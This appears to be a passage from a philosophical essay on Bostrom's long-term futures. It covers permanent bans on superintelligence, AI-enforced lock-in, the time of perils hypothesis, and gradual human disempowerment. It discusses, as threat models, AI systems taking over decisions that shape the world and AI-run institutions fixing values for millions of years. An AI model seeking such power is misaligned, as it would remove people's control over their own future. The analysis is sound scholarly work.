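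More efficient training methods would gradually make limits of this kind ineffective. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous system now takes 10^26 operations to train, and that better methods halve this number every year. After about seven years, the training run would fall below MIRI's limit. After about 13 years, it would take only 10^22 operations, which a home computer performing 10^14 operations a second could complete in roughly three years.

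A ban on research into better algorithms would slow this down, which is presumably one reason Yudkowsky and Soares want one. If the requirement halved only every 20 years, the home computer would become powerful enough after about 270 years. That would give people much more time to study safety, but it is a small part of 10,000 years. Nobody knows how few resources training could eventually need. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre does not seem physically necessary.

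Bostrom describes two ways improving technology could make a ban dangerous. If chips and algorithms kept getting better while large training runs were illegal, developers might make a sudden leap when the ban ended. If the ban instead lasted until people could run superintelligence on consumer hardware, nobody could control it. To avoid both problems, a permanent ban would have to stop progress in computing itself, or even reverse it.

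An exemption for national security would also defeat the purpose, because a ban with one would not be global relinquishment, no matter how many countries signed it. Bostrom warns that such an exemption would push AI work from civilian companies into the armed forces, where it would be less open and more focused on destructive uses.

### Making it last

A ban that worked everywhere would still have to last for tens of thousands of years. If it has the same chance *p* of failing each year, the chance that it lasts *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*.

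| Yearly chance of failure | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years | Lasts 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | Practically zero |
| 0.01% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.007% | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.0007% | 99% | 93% | 50% |

A ban with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year would last a thousand years on average, but would have only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. For an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.007 per cent, or 1 in 14,000. For an even chance of lasting Bostrom's 100,000 years, it would have to be a tenth of that.

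The risk of the ban failing also adds up across countries. If 200 countries each had an equal and independent chance of breaking the ban, each one's yearly chance would have to be about 1 in 3 million for the ban to have even odds of lasting 10,000 years. A plateau also requires other bans, which makes the task harder. Five independent bans, each with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of failure, would have less than a 1 per cent chance of all lasting 1,000 years.

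Past restraints are far too recent to show that humanity can give up a technology permanently and worldwide. Joy's "shining example" was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which President Nixon announced in 1969 without waiting for other countries. Joy explains that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but others could then copy them easily, so the United States would be safer if it never developed them. This reasoning would apply well to AI, because a large model is also expensive to train and cheap to copy.

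The Biological Weapons Convention, which followed in 1972, is a less encouraging model for enforcement because it has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a large scale. The convention survived, partly because a secret stockpile does not end the world if nobody uses it. A ban on superintelligence might not survive even one successful violation, and governments have far more use for AI than for biological weapons.

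Bans on human cloning have held partly because demand is low, whereas companies spend vast sums on AI. Rules like these are also easy to break. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, although scientists broadly agreed that nobody should do this yet. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, but only after the twins were born.

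The method that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for extinction shows how little these records prove. Cloned mammals have been public knowledge since 1997. If the restraint on human cloning has never failed in the 29 years since, that record rules out only a yearly chance of failure above about 8 per cent, at the one-in-ten level. Ruling out a yearly chance above 0.007 per cent at the same level would take a record of about 33,000 years.

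The assumption of a constant risk may be too pessimistic. A ban could become safer with age, as people stopped learning the relevant skills and came to find the technology disgusting. If the yearly risk were 1 per cent in the first century and halved in each century after that, the ban would have about a 13 per cent chance of lasting forever. But the risk could also rise, because cheaper training would let more people break the ban and more people might forget why it existed.

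A failure of the ban need not be final, because governments might notice a violation and stop it before anyone finished building the system. A large gap between what people are allowed to build and what would be dangerous would give governments more time to do this. The ban could survive a decade of bad government if a forbidden system took twenty years to develop, but if it took a weekend, a single lapse might be enough for someone to build one.

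### What the enforcers would have to become

The final difficulty in Bostrom's list is that worldwide mind control or surveillance might itself make the world posthuman.

Inspecting a few chip factories and several hundred data centres would not do that. It would resemble nuclear inspection, and most people would never notice it. But if an ordinary computer became powerful enough for advanced AI, such inspection would be too weak. Inspectors would have to monitor billions of machines and perhaps the people who used them, which might not be compatible with a human plateau. Bostrom also warns that a control system built for a pause could move the world towards totalitarianism.

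Governments could avoid some of this surveillance by giving up more technology. If nobody made advanced chips, the existing ones would eventually wear out, and inspectors could watch for new factories instead of searching homes. People would have to accept slower computers, and probably worse medicine and weather forecasts. They would also have to keep chipmaking knowledge from spreading again, which would become easier once few people had practised it. AI systems might enforce the ban more effectively, but a civilization that relied on advanced AI for enforcement would not really have given it up.

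### Whether it would be a good outcome

Bostrom's 2026 paper includes a simple calculation of what a permanent ban would cost people who are alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400 by keeping their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching it immediately increases their life expectancy when

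(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true if *x* is below about 97 per cent. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day without it.

The result depends mainly on the assumed gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. Counting each extra year as less valuable than the one before also favours more caution, but Bostrom finds that this does not radically change the overall picture.

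A longer version of the model allows for a delay. If the initial risk is *p*₀ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate *r*, the best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *m*₀ is the present yearly death rate, 1/40, and *m*₁ is the later one, 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative answer, the model recommends launching at once. With a 50 per cent initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about nine years. The launch would still have a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. With a 20 per cent initial risk, the wait is about eight months. The model recommends never launching only if the initial risk is extremely high and research does almost nothing to reduce it.

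*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström strongly criticizes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says in an online discussion of the paper that he would not necessarily endorse its moral stance all things considered. One commenter objected that existing people also want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences. The last of them is a reason to want a plateau.

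Counting future generations strengthens the case for a long delay but weakens the case for a permanent ban. Suppose civilization could last a billion years, and waiting 1,000 years would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The delay would use only a millionth of the available time, so anyone who cared equally about all future people would find it well worth it. A permanent ban would give up everything possible only above the posthuman boundary. Bostrom fears that it would prevent "the immense promise of superintelligence from ever being realized". If that promise is as great as he thinks, the loss would be an existential catastrophe.

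Joy writes that our material needs are limited and that economic growth, though largely a blessing, has not brought unmixed happiness. He draws on the writer Jacques Attali to contrast the old dream of eternal life with one of fraternity. Fraternity means finding happiness in the happiness of others, which does not require living for 500 years.

In reply, More argues that survival is not enough. He describes ageing and death as a "serial extinction" of humanity that we tolerate only because we are used to it, and he thinks it is unethical to hold back technologies that could end so much suffering. This is a serious objection to Joy's proposal, but it applies less to a plateau well above our present level. People there could have abolished hunger and cured most diseases, and might live to 120, without crossing any of Bostrom's thresholds. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year,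 13 trillion people would be born there over 100,000 years. Someone who thinks most of those lives would be good need not regard the plateau as a disaster, even if a posthuman future might have been better.

How bad a plateau would be depends largely on whether the people living in it could leave it. A ban that lasted 10,000 years would bind about 400 generations, and only the first would have chosen it. Creating superintelligence might also bind later generations, perhaps more firmly, because it may be impossible to undo. This is a good reason to wait, but it supports a ban that later generations can lift. If each generation could end the ban and decided not to, humanity would be leaving its potential unused without having lost it. If the founders made the ban impossible to repeal, it would be more likely to last, and Bostrom would have a much stronger case for calling it an existential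 catastrophe.

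## The argument that only extinction and posthumanity last

Even a ban that nobody could repeal might eventually break down. The last part of Bostrom's 2009 paper contains the materials for a more general argument, that humanity cannot stay in the human condition forever, whether on a plateau or in a cycle of collapses. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

- The human condition is a narrow band among the possible levels of development.
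- In each period, a civilization in that band has some chance of leaving it.
- That chance does not shrink towards zero fast enough to let a civilization stay forever.
- The only exits are extinction and posthumanity.
- No civilization comes back from either.

If all of these are true, every history ends in extinction or posthumanity, and those two states are the only attractors.

The band's narrowness is a reason to expect civilizations to leave it, but the other four premises would lead to the same conclusion even if the band were wide.

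Bostrom claims less than this. He thinks plateaus have "a bit more staying power" than cycles because a plateau can be completely static, whereas a cycle requires civilization to keep collapsing. He also allows that a posthuman civilization might return to the human condition, so he does not accept the last premise as it stands.

He does write that the cumulative probability of posthumanity never falls as time passes. But this is the probability that a civilization has *ever* become posthuman by a given date, so it would not fall even if the civilization later stopped being posthuman.

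### How small chances add up

The *exit probability* is the chance that a civilization leaves its present state within a given period or cycle. If it is always *p*, the chance of still being in that state after *n* cycles is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a hypothetical exit probability of 5 per cent, a civilization has about a 60 per cent chance of still cycling after 10 cycles and a 0.6 per cent chance after 100. If each cycle took 500 years, 100 cycles would take 50,000 years, half of Bostrom's horizon.

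How histories divide between extinction and posthumanity depends only on the ratio of the two chances. For example, the 5 per cent chance of exit in each cycle might consist of a 3 per cent chance of extinction and a 2 per cent chance of posthumanity. If *E* is the chance of eventual extinction, then *E* = 0.03 + 0.95*E*, which gives *E* = 0.03/0.05, or 60 per cent. The other 40 per cent of histories become posthuman. If both chances were a hundred times smaller, the split would be the same, but it would take about 10,000 cycles instead of 100 for nearly all histories to reach one of the two outcomes.

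The conclusion holds even if the cycles differ. People could learn from one collapse and forget the lessons of the next, and almost every history would still leave the band eventually, as long as the chance of leaving never dropped below some fixed minimum above zero.

Using an average is risky, however, when the true exit probability is unknown. Suppose it is equally likely to be 5 per cent or 0.01 per cent. The average is about 2.5 per cent, and if that were the constant chance of exit, 8 per cent of histories would still be cycling after 100 cycles. The correct figure is about 50 per cent, because nearly all the histories with the lower exit probability would still be cycling. A civilization that had stayed in the band for a very long time would therefore have good evidence that leaving was harder than it looked.

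### Chances that shrink

Bostrom makes an explicit exception for a chance of leaving that "converges to zero at a sufficiently rapid rate". The rate matters because a chance that shrinks towards zero too slowly still makes leaving all but certain in the long run. If the chances in successive periods are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of never leaving is zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it is 1/2.

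| Exit probability in successive cycles | Still cycling after 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | 9% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% | 50% |

These figures come from multiplying together the chances of staying in each cycle. If the chances of leaving are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 1/(*n* + 1) after *n* cycles, and this falls towards zero as *n* grows. If the chances of leaving are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chances of staying are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. Their product after *n* cycles is (*n* + 2)/(2*n* + 2), which never falls below one half.

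If leaving is never certain in any one cycle, there is a nonzero chance of never leaving exactly when the probabilities of leaving in each cycle add up to a finite total. For example, 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on adds up to about 0.64, while 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit.

The exit probability of a cycle of collapses seems unlikely to shrink this quickly. Asteroids and other natural hazards would give every society that could not defend itself a fairly constant chance of extinction, even though each civilization might have a worse chance of becoming posthuman than the one before, perhaps because fuel was running out. A collapse would also destroy much of whatever defence people had built. People on a technologically advanced plateau, by contrast, could keep improving their protection against accidents, rebellions and natural disasters without ever losing it.

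It is also logically possible for the exit probability to be exactly zero. Bostrom notes earlier in the paper that a closed system with a finite number of possible states must either settle into one of them or return to states it has already been in. If the system is also deterministic, then once it repeats a state it must repeat everything that followed. A civilization like that could cycle forever within the human band.

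Bostrom rejects the cyclical view for the actual world, because the universe has a finite age and humans have not existed long enough to have been in every possible condition. Civilization is also not a closed system, since asteroids can hit it from outside. And a society that rebuilds among ruins, with less coal than its predecessor had, has not returned to its predecessor's state.

### How a society could lock itself in

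*Lock-in* means fixing institutions or values so firmly that they persist for a very long time. The forum post *What is lock-in* collects several definitions, including one under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. It also includes a narrower definition from the physicist Jess Riedel, in which lock-in happens if AI forms a *singleton* whose values do not change. Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

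The Cold Takes blog post *Weak point in “most important century”* calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of an argument that this century may determine the very long-run future. The blog had earlier suggested that AI could lead to societies that are stable for billions of years, and the post describes that discussion as "pretty hand-wavy".

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) made a more detailed case in *AGI and lock-in*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can, would make it technically feasible to perfectly preserve detailed descriptions of many kinds of values. They also think people could build AI-based institutions that would very probably pursue such values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

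Human institutions change partly because their members die and each generation understands the founders a little differently. An institution run by AI systems could avoid this by storing its goals as data in many places, regularly comparing the copies, and correcting any that differed from the majority. It could check the AI systems in the same way and replace any that had drifted from the original with a fresh copy.

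A made-up example shows how powerful this is. If each copy of a binary digit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong by the end of a year, a majority vote among three copies reduces the chance of an error to 0.03 per cent. With 15 copies, the chance is less than one in a trillion. For a file of a billion digits, 25 copies would reduce the chance of any uncorrected error in a year to about 1 in 20 billion, and each further pair of copies would divide that chance by about 26.

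If the institution added two copies every year, the yearly chances of error would add up to a finite total. Its goals would then have a real chance of never changing, which is the exception in Bostrom's argument. An institution couldn't add copies forever in a finite universe, but it could add them for long enough to make corrupted data a smaller threat than the others it faces.

The obvious objection is that the calculation treats errors as independent. If the founders made a mistake in the original instructions, every copy would contain it. A hostile group that took over the comparison program could rewrite all the copies at once. If the chance of a failure affecting every copy were 1 in 100,000 each year, the institution would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 years, however many copies it kept.

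Perfect records also leave room for disagreement about how to apply them, just as courts disagree about constitutions whose wording nobody disputes. One answer is to preserve the interpreter too, for example by storing a copy of the original AI system and consulting it about each hard case. But that copy would need to learn about the new circumstances, and what it learned might change its judgement. This is a serious difficulty for a society that keeps growing and meeting new situations, but much less so for a static one, where hardly anything new happens. Lock-in may therefore be easiest on a plateau.

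Lock-in also requires enough power to defeat every rival, which is why Riedel's definition includes a singleton. And it requires AI systems that reliably have the goals their makers intended, which researchers do not yet know how to guarantee.

Even if all this is feasible, perhaps few people would use it to preserve a plateau. The same methods could lock in expansion, scientific research or life extension, any of which could make a civilization posthuman and help keep it that way. Rulers who could fix the world's institutions forever would probably be tempted by a cure for ageing. They could keep it for themselves without making the world posthuman, since a few very old rulers would hardly affect average life expectancy, but to preserve the plateau they would have to keep refusing it to everyone else.

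Lock-in therefore makes a lasting plateau possible without making one likely. Even so, lock-in is the best reason to doubt that the exit probability must stay high. An institution with a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years would have about a 1 in 10 million chance of failing each year, and about a 99 per cent chance of lasting Bostrom's 100,000 years.

### Whether the definition does the work

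A defender of the argument could reply that a society locked in by AI would already be posthuman. In such a society, three billion people might live for about 80 years, with ordinary minds and troubles, while a few thousand AI systems prevent anyone from developing new technology. This society would meet none of Bostrom's five specific criteria for posthumanity, but permanent government by machines might meet the open criterion at the end of his list.

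This reply would save the argument, but it would stretch "posthumanity" to include a million years in which people lived and died much as they do today. We could then know that the future was bound to be posthuman without knowing whether human life would stay roughly the same.

The same move could rule out almost any example of a lasting plateau. People today are used to rapid change, so one could say that a society that had not changed for a million years was profoundly unlike ours, and that its stability alone made it posthuman. Every sufficiently long plateau would then be posthuman by definition, and no evidence could count against the claim that plateaus end.

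Bostrom's argument is narrower. His doubt applies only to plateaus enforced by methods such as global mind control, and some plateaus would need no enforcement. A poor farming society in a ruined climate, or a population that forgot old ideas as fast as it found new ones, could stay at the same level without any radical change to human life. Showing that such plateaus would end requires an empirical claim, such as that an asteroid would eventually hit or that somebody would eventually find a way to grow more food.

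The argument is therefore not true by definition as long as its defenders either drop the open criterion and use only the five specific ones, or name in advance the kinds of government that would count as a profound change. With the five criteria alone, the society with AI guardians is a plateau, so defenders have to show that its guardians would eventually fail.

### Whether risk would fall after a dangerous period

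A posthuman civilization that faces a constant risk of extinction, however small, will eventually die out, so only extinction would be permanent. Bostrom gives three reasons why the risk might instead fall to a very low level once humanity has survived the next few centuries.

A civilization that had survived the creation of superintelligence could rely on superintelligent planning. This should help a great deal against asteroids and accidents, but less against enemies that have superintelligent planners too. All of this assumes that the superintelligence cares about the civilization's survival.

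People may also settle other planets and star systems. In an invented example, the number of self-sustaining settlements doubles every century, starting from one. Each has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing in any century, and the survivors resettle any that fail. The chance that all of them fail is 10 per cent in the first century, 1 per cent in the second, 0.01 per cent in the third and one in 100 million in the fourth. These chances add up to a finite total, and the civilization would have about an 89 per cent chance of lasting forever.

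The rule that would allow a plateau to last can also allow posthumanity to last, but again only if settlements fail independently. If a danger that could reach every settlement, such as a war or a hostile AI system, had a 0.1 per cent chance of striking each century, the civilization would last about 100,000 years on average, no matter how many planets it settled. Distance would protect settlements from a disease much better than from a weapon that could travel between stars.

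Bostrom's remaining reason is that people may soon have invented most of the revolutionary technologies that can exist. He suggests that if those inventions were going to cause an existential disaster, they would have done so by then. This reasoning works for dangers that come with the act of invention, such as an experiment that might go wrong the first time, but not for weapons that remain dangerous for as long as they exist. For example, the risk of nuclear war remained after humanity survived the invention of the hydrogen bomb.

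The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized the general idea that risk is high now but will soon become very low, which he calls the *time of perils hypothesis* after Carl Sagan's phrase. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the version that he later published as *High risk, low reward*, the basic model gives every century the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

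*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If *v* is 1, this is also the average number of further centuries that humanity survives. That average is four if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 per cent.

In the basic model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*, however high the risk is. At a higher risk there is more danger to remove, but humanity is also more likely to die out soon afterwards, so there is less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Thorstad uses this result to dispute the common assumption, described in Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), that high estimates of the risk strengthen the case for reducing it.

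When the model is changed, higher estimates of risk often weaken the case for reducing it. If a century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the present century when the risk is 20 per cent, but 49,950 times when it is 0.2 per cent. Even cutting the risk by 90 per cent in every future century would be worth only 45 times the present century if the risk started at 20 per cent.

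Thorstad concludes that people who think the present risk is high and also think that reducing it has astronomical value need the time of perils hypothesis. In his model of the hypothesis, the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then drops to *r*ₗ, and the expected value becomes

*V* = *v*[(1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*)(1 − *r*)/*r* + (1 − *r*)^*N*(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ]

The table uses this formula to show how many more centuries humanity would survive on average, given some illustrative numbers and a risk of 20 per cent during the dangerous period.

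| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 5 centuries | 35 | 3,279 |
| 20 centuries | 5 | 119 |
| Never ends | 4 | 4 |

A long future thus requires the danger to pass quickly and the later risk to be extremely low. Thorstad argues that the empirical assumption that both conditions will be met is "not well supported".

He questions the value of reducing risk, but his criticism matters just as much for the claim that posthumanity lasts. He cites Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, and a 2008 conference whose participants gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by then. Anyone who accepts figures like these and still expects a posthuman civilization to survive for 100,000 years must believe that the risk will fall enormously, and so that our own time is unusually dangerous.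 Someone who thinks the risk is already tiny can expect a long future without believing this.

Even if the time of perils hypothesis were true as Thorstad states it, posthumanity would not be permanent, because the risk after the perilous period is low but constant. At 0.01 per cent a century, a civilization would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving for ten million years. Posthumanity would be permanent only if the risk kept falling, as it does in the example of the settlements.

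### Falling back from posthumanity

A posthuman civilization could also return to the human condition. Bostrom suggests that the yearly chance of this might fall over time, for much the same reasons that the risk of extinction might.

How easily a civilization could stop being posthuman depends on what made it posthuman. If it qualified only because it had two trillion people, and its population began to shrink by 1 per cent a year, it would fall below the population threshold in about 70 years, perhaps without any disaster. A cure for ageing would be harder to lose, especially if doctors on many planets knew how to make it, because people would have to forget it everywhere or stop wanting it.

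Reversion to the human condition also requires survivors. If everyone in a civilization were an upload and all the computers failed, the result would be extinction. If a minority of ordinary humans still lived alongside the uploads, the same disaster would return civilization to the human condition. Keeping such a minority would therefore make reversion more likely and extinction less likely.

Even a small chance of reversion changes where histories end. In the earlier example, a civilization in the human band had a 3 per cent chance of extinction and a 2 per cent chance of becoming posthuman in each cycle, so 60 per cent of histories ended in extinction. If a posthuman civilization never goes extinct directly but has a 1 per cent chance per cycle of falling back into the human band, every history eventually ends in extinction. Each return exposes civilization to the 3 per cent risk again,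 and the returns continue until it goes extinct.

Yet these histories spend most of their time in the posthuman condition, even though it is transient. They last 100 cycles on average, about 33 in the human condition and 67 in the posthuman one.

### What the eventual outcome tells us

The same is true of a plateau. In the earlier example, a plateau has a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year. If 60 per cent of endings are extinctions, 40 per cent are passages to posthumanity, and both are permanent, the chances of each condition at different times are as shown in the table.

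| Time from now | Plateau | Extinct | Posthuman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| 1 million years | 37% | 38% | 25% |
| 10 million years | 0.005% | 60% | 40% |

The argument that only extinction and posthumanity last is correct about this civilization, but it would be a poor guide to the next 100,000 years. If the plateau lasted a million years, its average length, 130 trillion people would be born during it at today's birth rate. The plateau's eventual end would make little practical difference to them.

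People can live through a long period of stasis without seeing any sign that it will end. Bostrom quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who observed that the records of the earliest civilizations contain no hint that anyone expected material conditions to change. Those conditions did change, so a long period of stasis does not prove that stasis will continue.

A million-year plateau would be short compared with the history of the Earth but long compared with that of our species. Bostrom compresses the Earth's history into a single year, in which *Homo sapiens* appears less than 12 minutes before the end. On that scale, the plateau would last about two hours. On the figures in his paper, that is at least five times as long as our species has existed so far.

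The argument also fails over the longest timescales if physics eventually makes intelligent life impossible, because posthumanity will then end too and every history will finish in extinction. In that case, histories can settle into *two* states only over some middle range of time, long enough for civilizations to have either died out or become posthuman, and short enough for the posthuman ones to have survived.

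There may be a range of timescales over which almost all civilizations have left the human condition but most posthuman ones have not yet died out. Whether there is depends on how much more likely a civilization is to leave the human condition than a posthuman one is to die out. Suppose the chances are 5 per cent and 0.01 per cent per 500-year cycle. After 50,000 years, fewer than 1 in 100 civilizations would still be in the human condition, while posthuman ones would last about five million years on average. But if lock-in also reduced the chance of leaving a plateau to 0.01 per cent per cycle, the plateau would last as long on average as posthumanity.

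## Futures that fit none of the four families

In the argument that only extinction and posthumanity last, humanity is one civilization in one condition at a time. Bostrom presents his four families as an outline and does not argue that they cover every possibility. We therefore need to check whether a future can belong to more than one family and whether some futures belong to none.

The families are mutually exclusive only because each future is classified by the pattern it finally settles into, which ignores almost everything that happened before. At a horizon of 100,000 years, a posthuman civilization that flourished for 90,000 years and then died out would belong to the extinction family, as would a humanity that destroyed itself next decade.

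The families are not exhaustive, and much of the reason is the way Bostrom draws his graph.

### One line and one axis

A single line gives humanity one level of development at each date. If two groups develop differently, the line has to show either their average or the more advanced group. A single axis for technology also makes any two futures with the same technology look identical, even if they differ in who governs and how people live.

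Bostrom defends the axis by saying that technological capability helps to set the "ground rules" of civilization, which he thinks people can accept without believing that technology determines everything. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) reports the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through. Bostrom's axis measures how many doors are open, but not which ones people go through. Two civilizations could have the same doors open and go through different ones, or only some of their people might go through.

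### A humanity that divides

Humanity could split, with some people curing ageing, enhancing their minds and settling other planets while the rest stay on Earth and live much as we do. Jedlička expects technology to spread at different speeds under different political regimes, which could start such a split. *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (2009) describes a milder version that the futures researcher Jim Dator used with students. In it, engineered intelligent beings do almost all the work, and a few old-fashioned human groups keep the old political and economic systems going in remembrance of the past.

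Bostrom's criteria for a posthuman condition give inconsistent answers when only part of the population is enhanced, because they count people in different ways. One requires enhanced minds in a "large fraction" of the population, another requires control of sensory input for a majority, and a third requires an average life expectancy above 500 years. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine in ten newborns will live to 80 and the other one can expect 5,000 years. Average life expectancy is then 572 years, so the world is posthuman even though most people live to 80. If the long-lived tenth can expect only 4,000 years, the average is 472 and the world is still in the human condition, unless it meets another criterion.

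Most divided futures could count as posthumanity, and those in which the enhanced group is very small could count as plateau. Either choice hides what happens to one group and how the groups affect each other, which matters for whether a human condition can last. Posthuman neighbours could deflect asteroids, supply vaccines and stop wars, so an unchanged population under their protection might last far longer than one without it. Some of its members could join the neighbours without ending the way of life of those who stayed, if enough people stayed. But the neighbours could also destroy the unchanged population at any time. How long it lasted would depend mostly on what they wanted, which a single line cannot represent.

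### Prosperity without influence

People might also remain healthy and well off while AI systems gradually took over the decisions that shape their world. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that this could happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities and without any AI system plotting to seize power.

The paper begins by explaining why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but the systems also need people to function. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent, so businesses need people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much damage it can do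 before it dies out with them.

If AI systems did all this work better and more cheaply, each of these ties would weaken. A company that kept human oversight would lose business to one that did not, and a country that kept human commanders might fear losing a war. Kulveit and colleagues add that fixing a problem in one system can put more strain on another. For instance, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone a generous income, but citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

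In *relative disempowerment*, the milder of two outcomes, people keep their wealth but lose their share of influence. Suppose, for illustration, that people direct 99 per cent of all spending and AI systems direct 1 per cent. If human spending grows by 2 per cent a year and AI spending by 10 per cent, then after a century people are about seven times as rich but direct only about 5 per cent of spending. In *absolute disempowerment*, people cannot reliably meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

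Kulveit and colleagues consider permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe even if nobody's quality of life falls below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards the ends it chose. This is a value judgement, and someone who cared only about welfare could reject it. A person who lives comfortably for 90 years under wise machines has lost something, but the loss is not obviously comparable to extinction.

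Their main evidence that the ties matter comes from *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and army, and no existing state shows what happens when a government doesn't need its people at all.

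Jedlička objects that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People act on what they believe is coming, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He therefore thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden upheaval, which he calls a *social singularity*.

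The objection is a good argument against treating the slide as inevitable, but it is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they suggest ways to strengthen human control. They also include an effect of expectations, but it speeds up the slide. People who expect machines to take over a skill stop learning it, which makes the takeover more likely. The timing of resistance probably matters more than whether it occurs, because a strike or a mutiny works while the economy and the army still need people, and hardly at all afterwards.

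If the slide did happen, its place among the four families would depend on details that have little to do with the slide itself. If AI systems count as persons, there might be enough of them to make the world posthuman. Even if they don't, the open clause at the end of Bostrom's list might apply. Otherwise, people would still be living in the human condition while technology rose far above it, which fits no family. Calling the result posthumanity would group it with a world in which people had the same machines but remained in charge of them.

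Absolute disempowerment could eventually kill everyone, and the future would then belong to the extinction family. That classification would be correct, but it would date the disaster too late. If people lost the last of their influence in 2150 and died out in 2400, the decisive event would have come 250 years before extinction.

### Decline without collapse

A civilization could lose its technology so slowly that nothing ever resembled a collapse. Suppose that energy use per person is a fair measure of development and falls by 0.001 per cent a year. Over an 80-year lifetime it would fall by less than a thousandth. After 100,000 years it would have fallen by 63 per cent and would still be falling. This would not be a plateau, because the level would have changed too much, or a recurrent collapse, because there would have been no crash and no recovery.

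The difficulty mostly disappears over unlimited time. A line that only ever falls, but never below some minimum, must approach a fixed level, which makes it a plateau. If the only minimum is zero people, it ends in extinction. Slow decline is therefore a separate pattern at Bostrom's horizon, but at a longer one it is only a stage on the way to a plateau or extinction. Classifying it by its end would hide the most practical fact about it, which is that people had thousands of years to reverse it but doing so never seemed urgent in any given year.

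The four families leave out one possibility even when humanity's future is drawn as a single line on a single axis. The lowest band of the graph is the prehuman condition, and none of the families ends there. If our descendants lost industry, farming, fire and finally language, they could survive indefinitely as clever animals. Bostrom separates dying out from turning into another species and leaves the second for his discussion of posthumanity, but these descendants would not be posthuman in any of his senses. Such a future seems very unlikely within 100,000 years, because language helps people survive in almost any environment.

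### Change that never settles

The four families all describe a lasting pattern, but humanity's future might not have one. A civilization could spend 20,000 years on a plateau, become posthuman, fall back after a war, collapse twice and rise again, with no pattern to the order of these changes.

Having only finitely many possible states does not rule out endless irregular change, as long as chance plays some part in history. A closed system with finitely many states must either stop changing or return to old ones, and Bostrom adds that even a system with infinitely many states may have only finitely many that anyone could tell apart. But a system can return to old states without following a pattern. Someone who rolls a die forever will see each of its six faces again and again without the sequence ever settling down.

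Extinction is the main threat to this kind of future. As with posthumanity, the changes could continue indefinitely only if the risk of extinction fell quickly enough.

If all the changes stayed within the human band, one could stretch the recurrent collapse family to include them. If some crossed between the human and posthuman conditions, the classification would depend on when somebody made it. Take the earlier example of reversion, in which a human civilization has a 2 per cent chance of becoming posthuman in each 500-year cycle and a posthuman one has a 1 per cent chance of falling back, but suppose that the civilization never goes extinct. Each stay in the human condition lasts 25,000 years on average, and each stay in the posthuman condition lasts 50,000. A historian might see two or three changes in 100,000 years and mistake the latest condition for the final one. Saying that this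 civilization spends two thirds of its time in a posthuman condition is more useful than assigning it to a family.

### A halt that people intend to end

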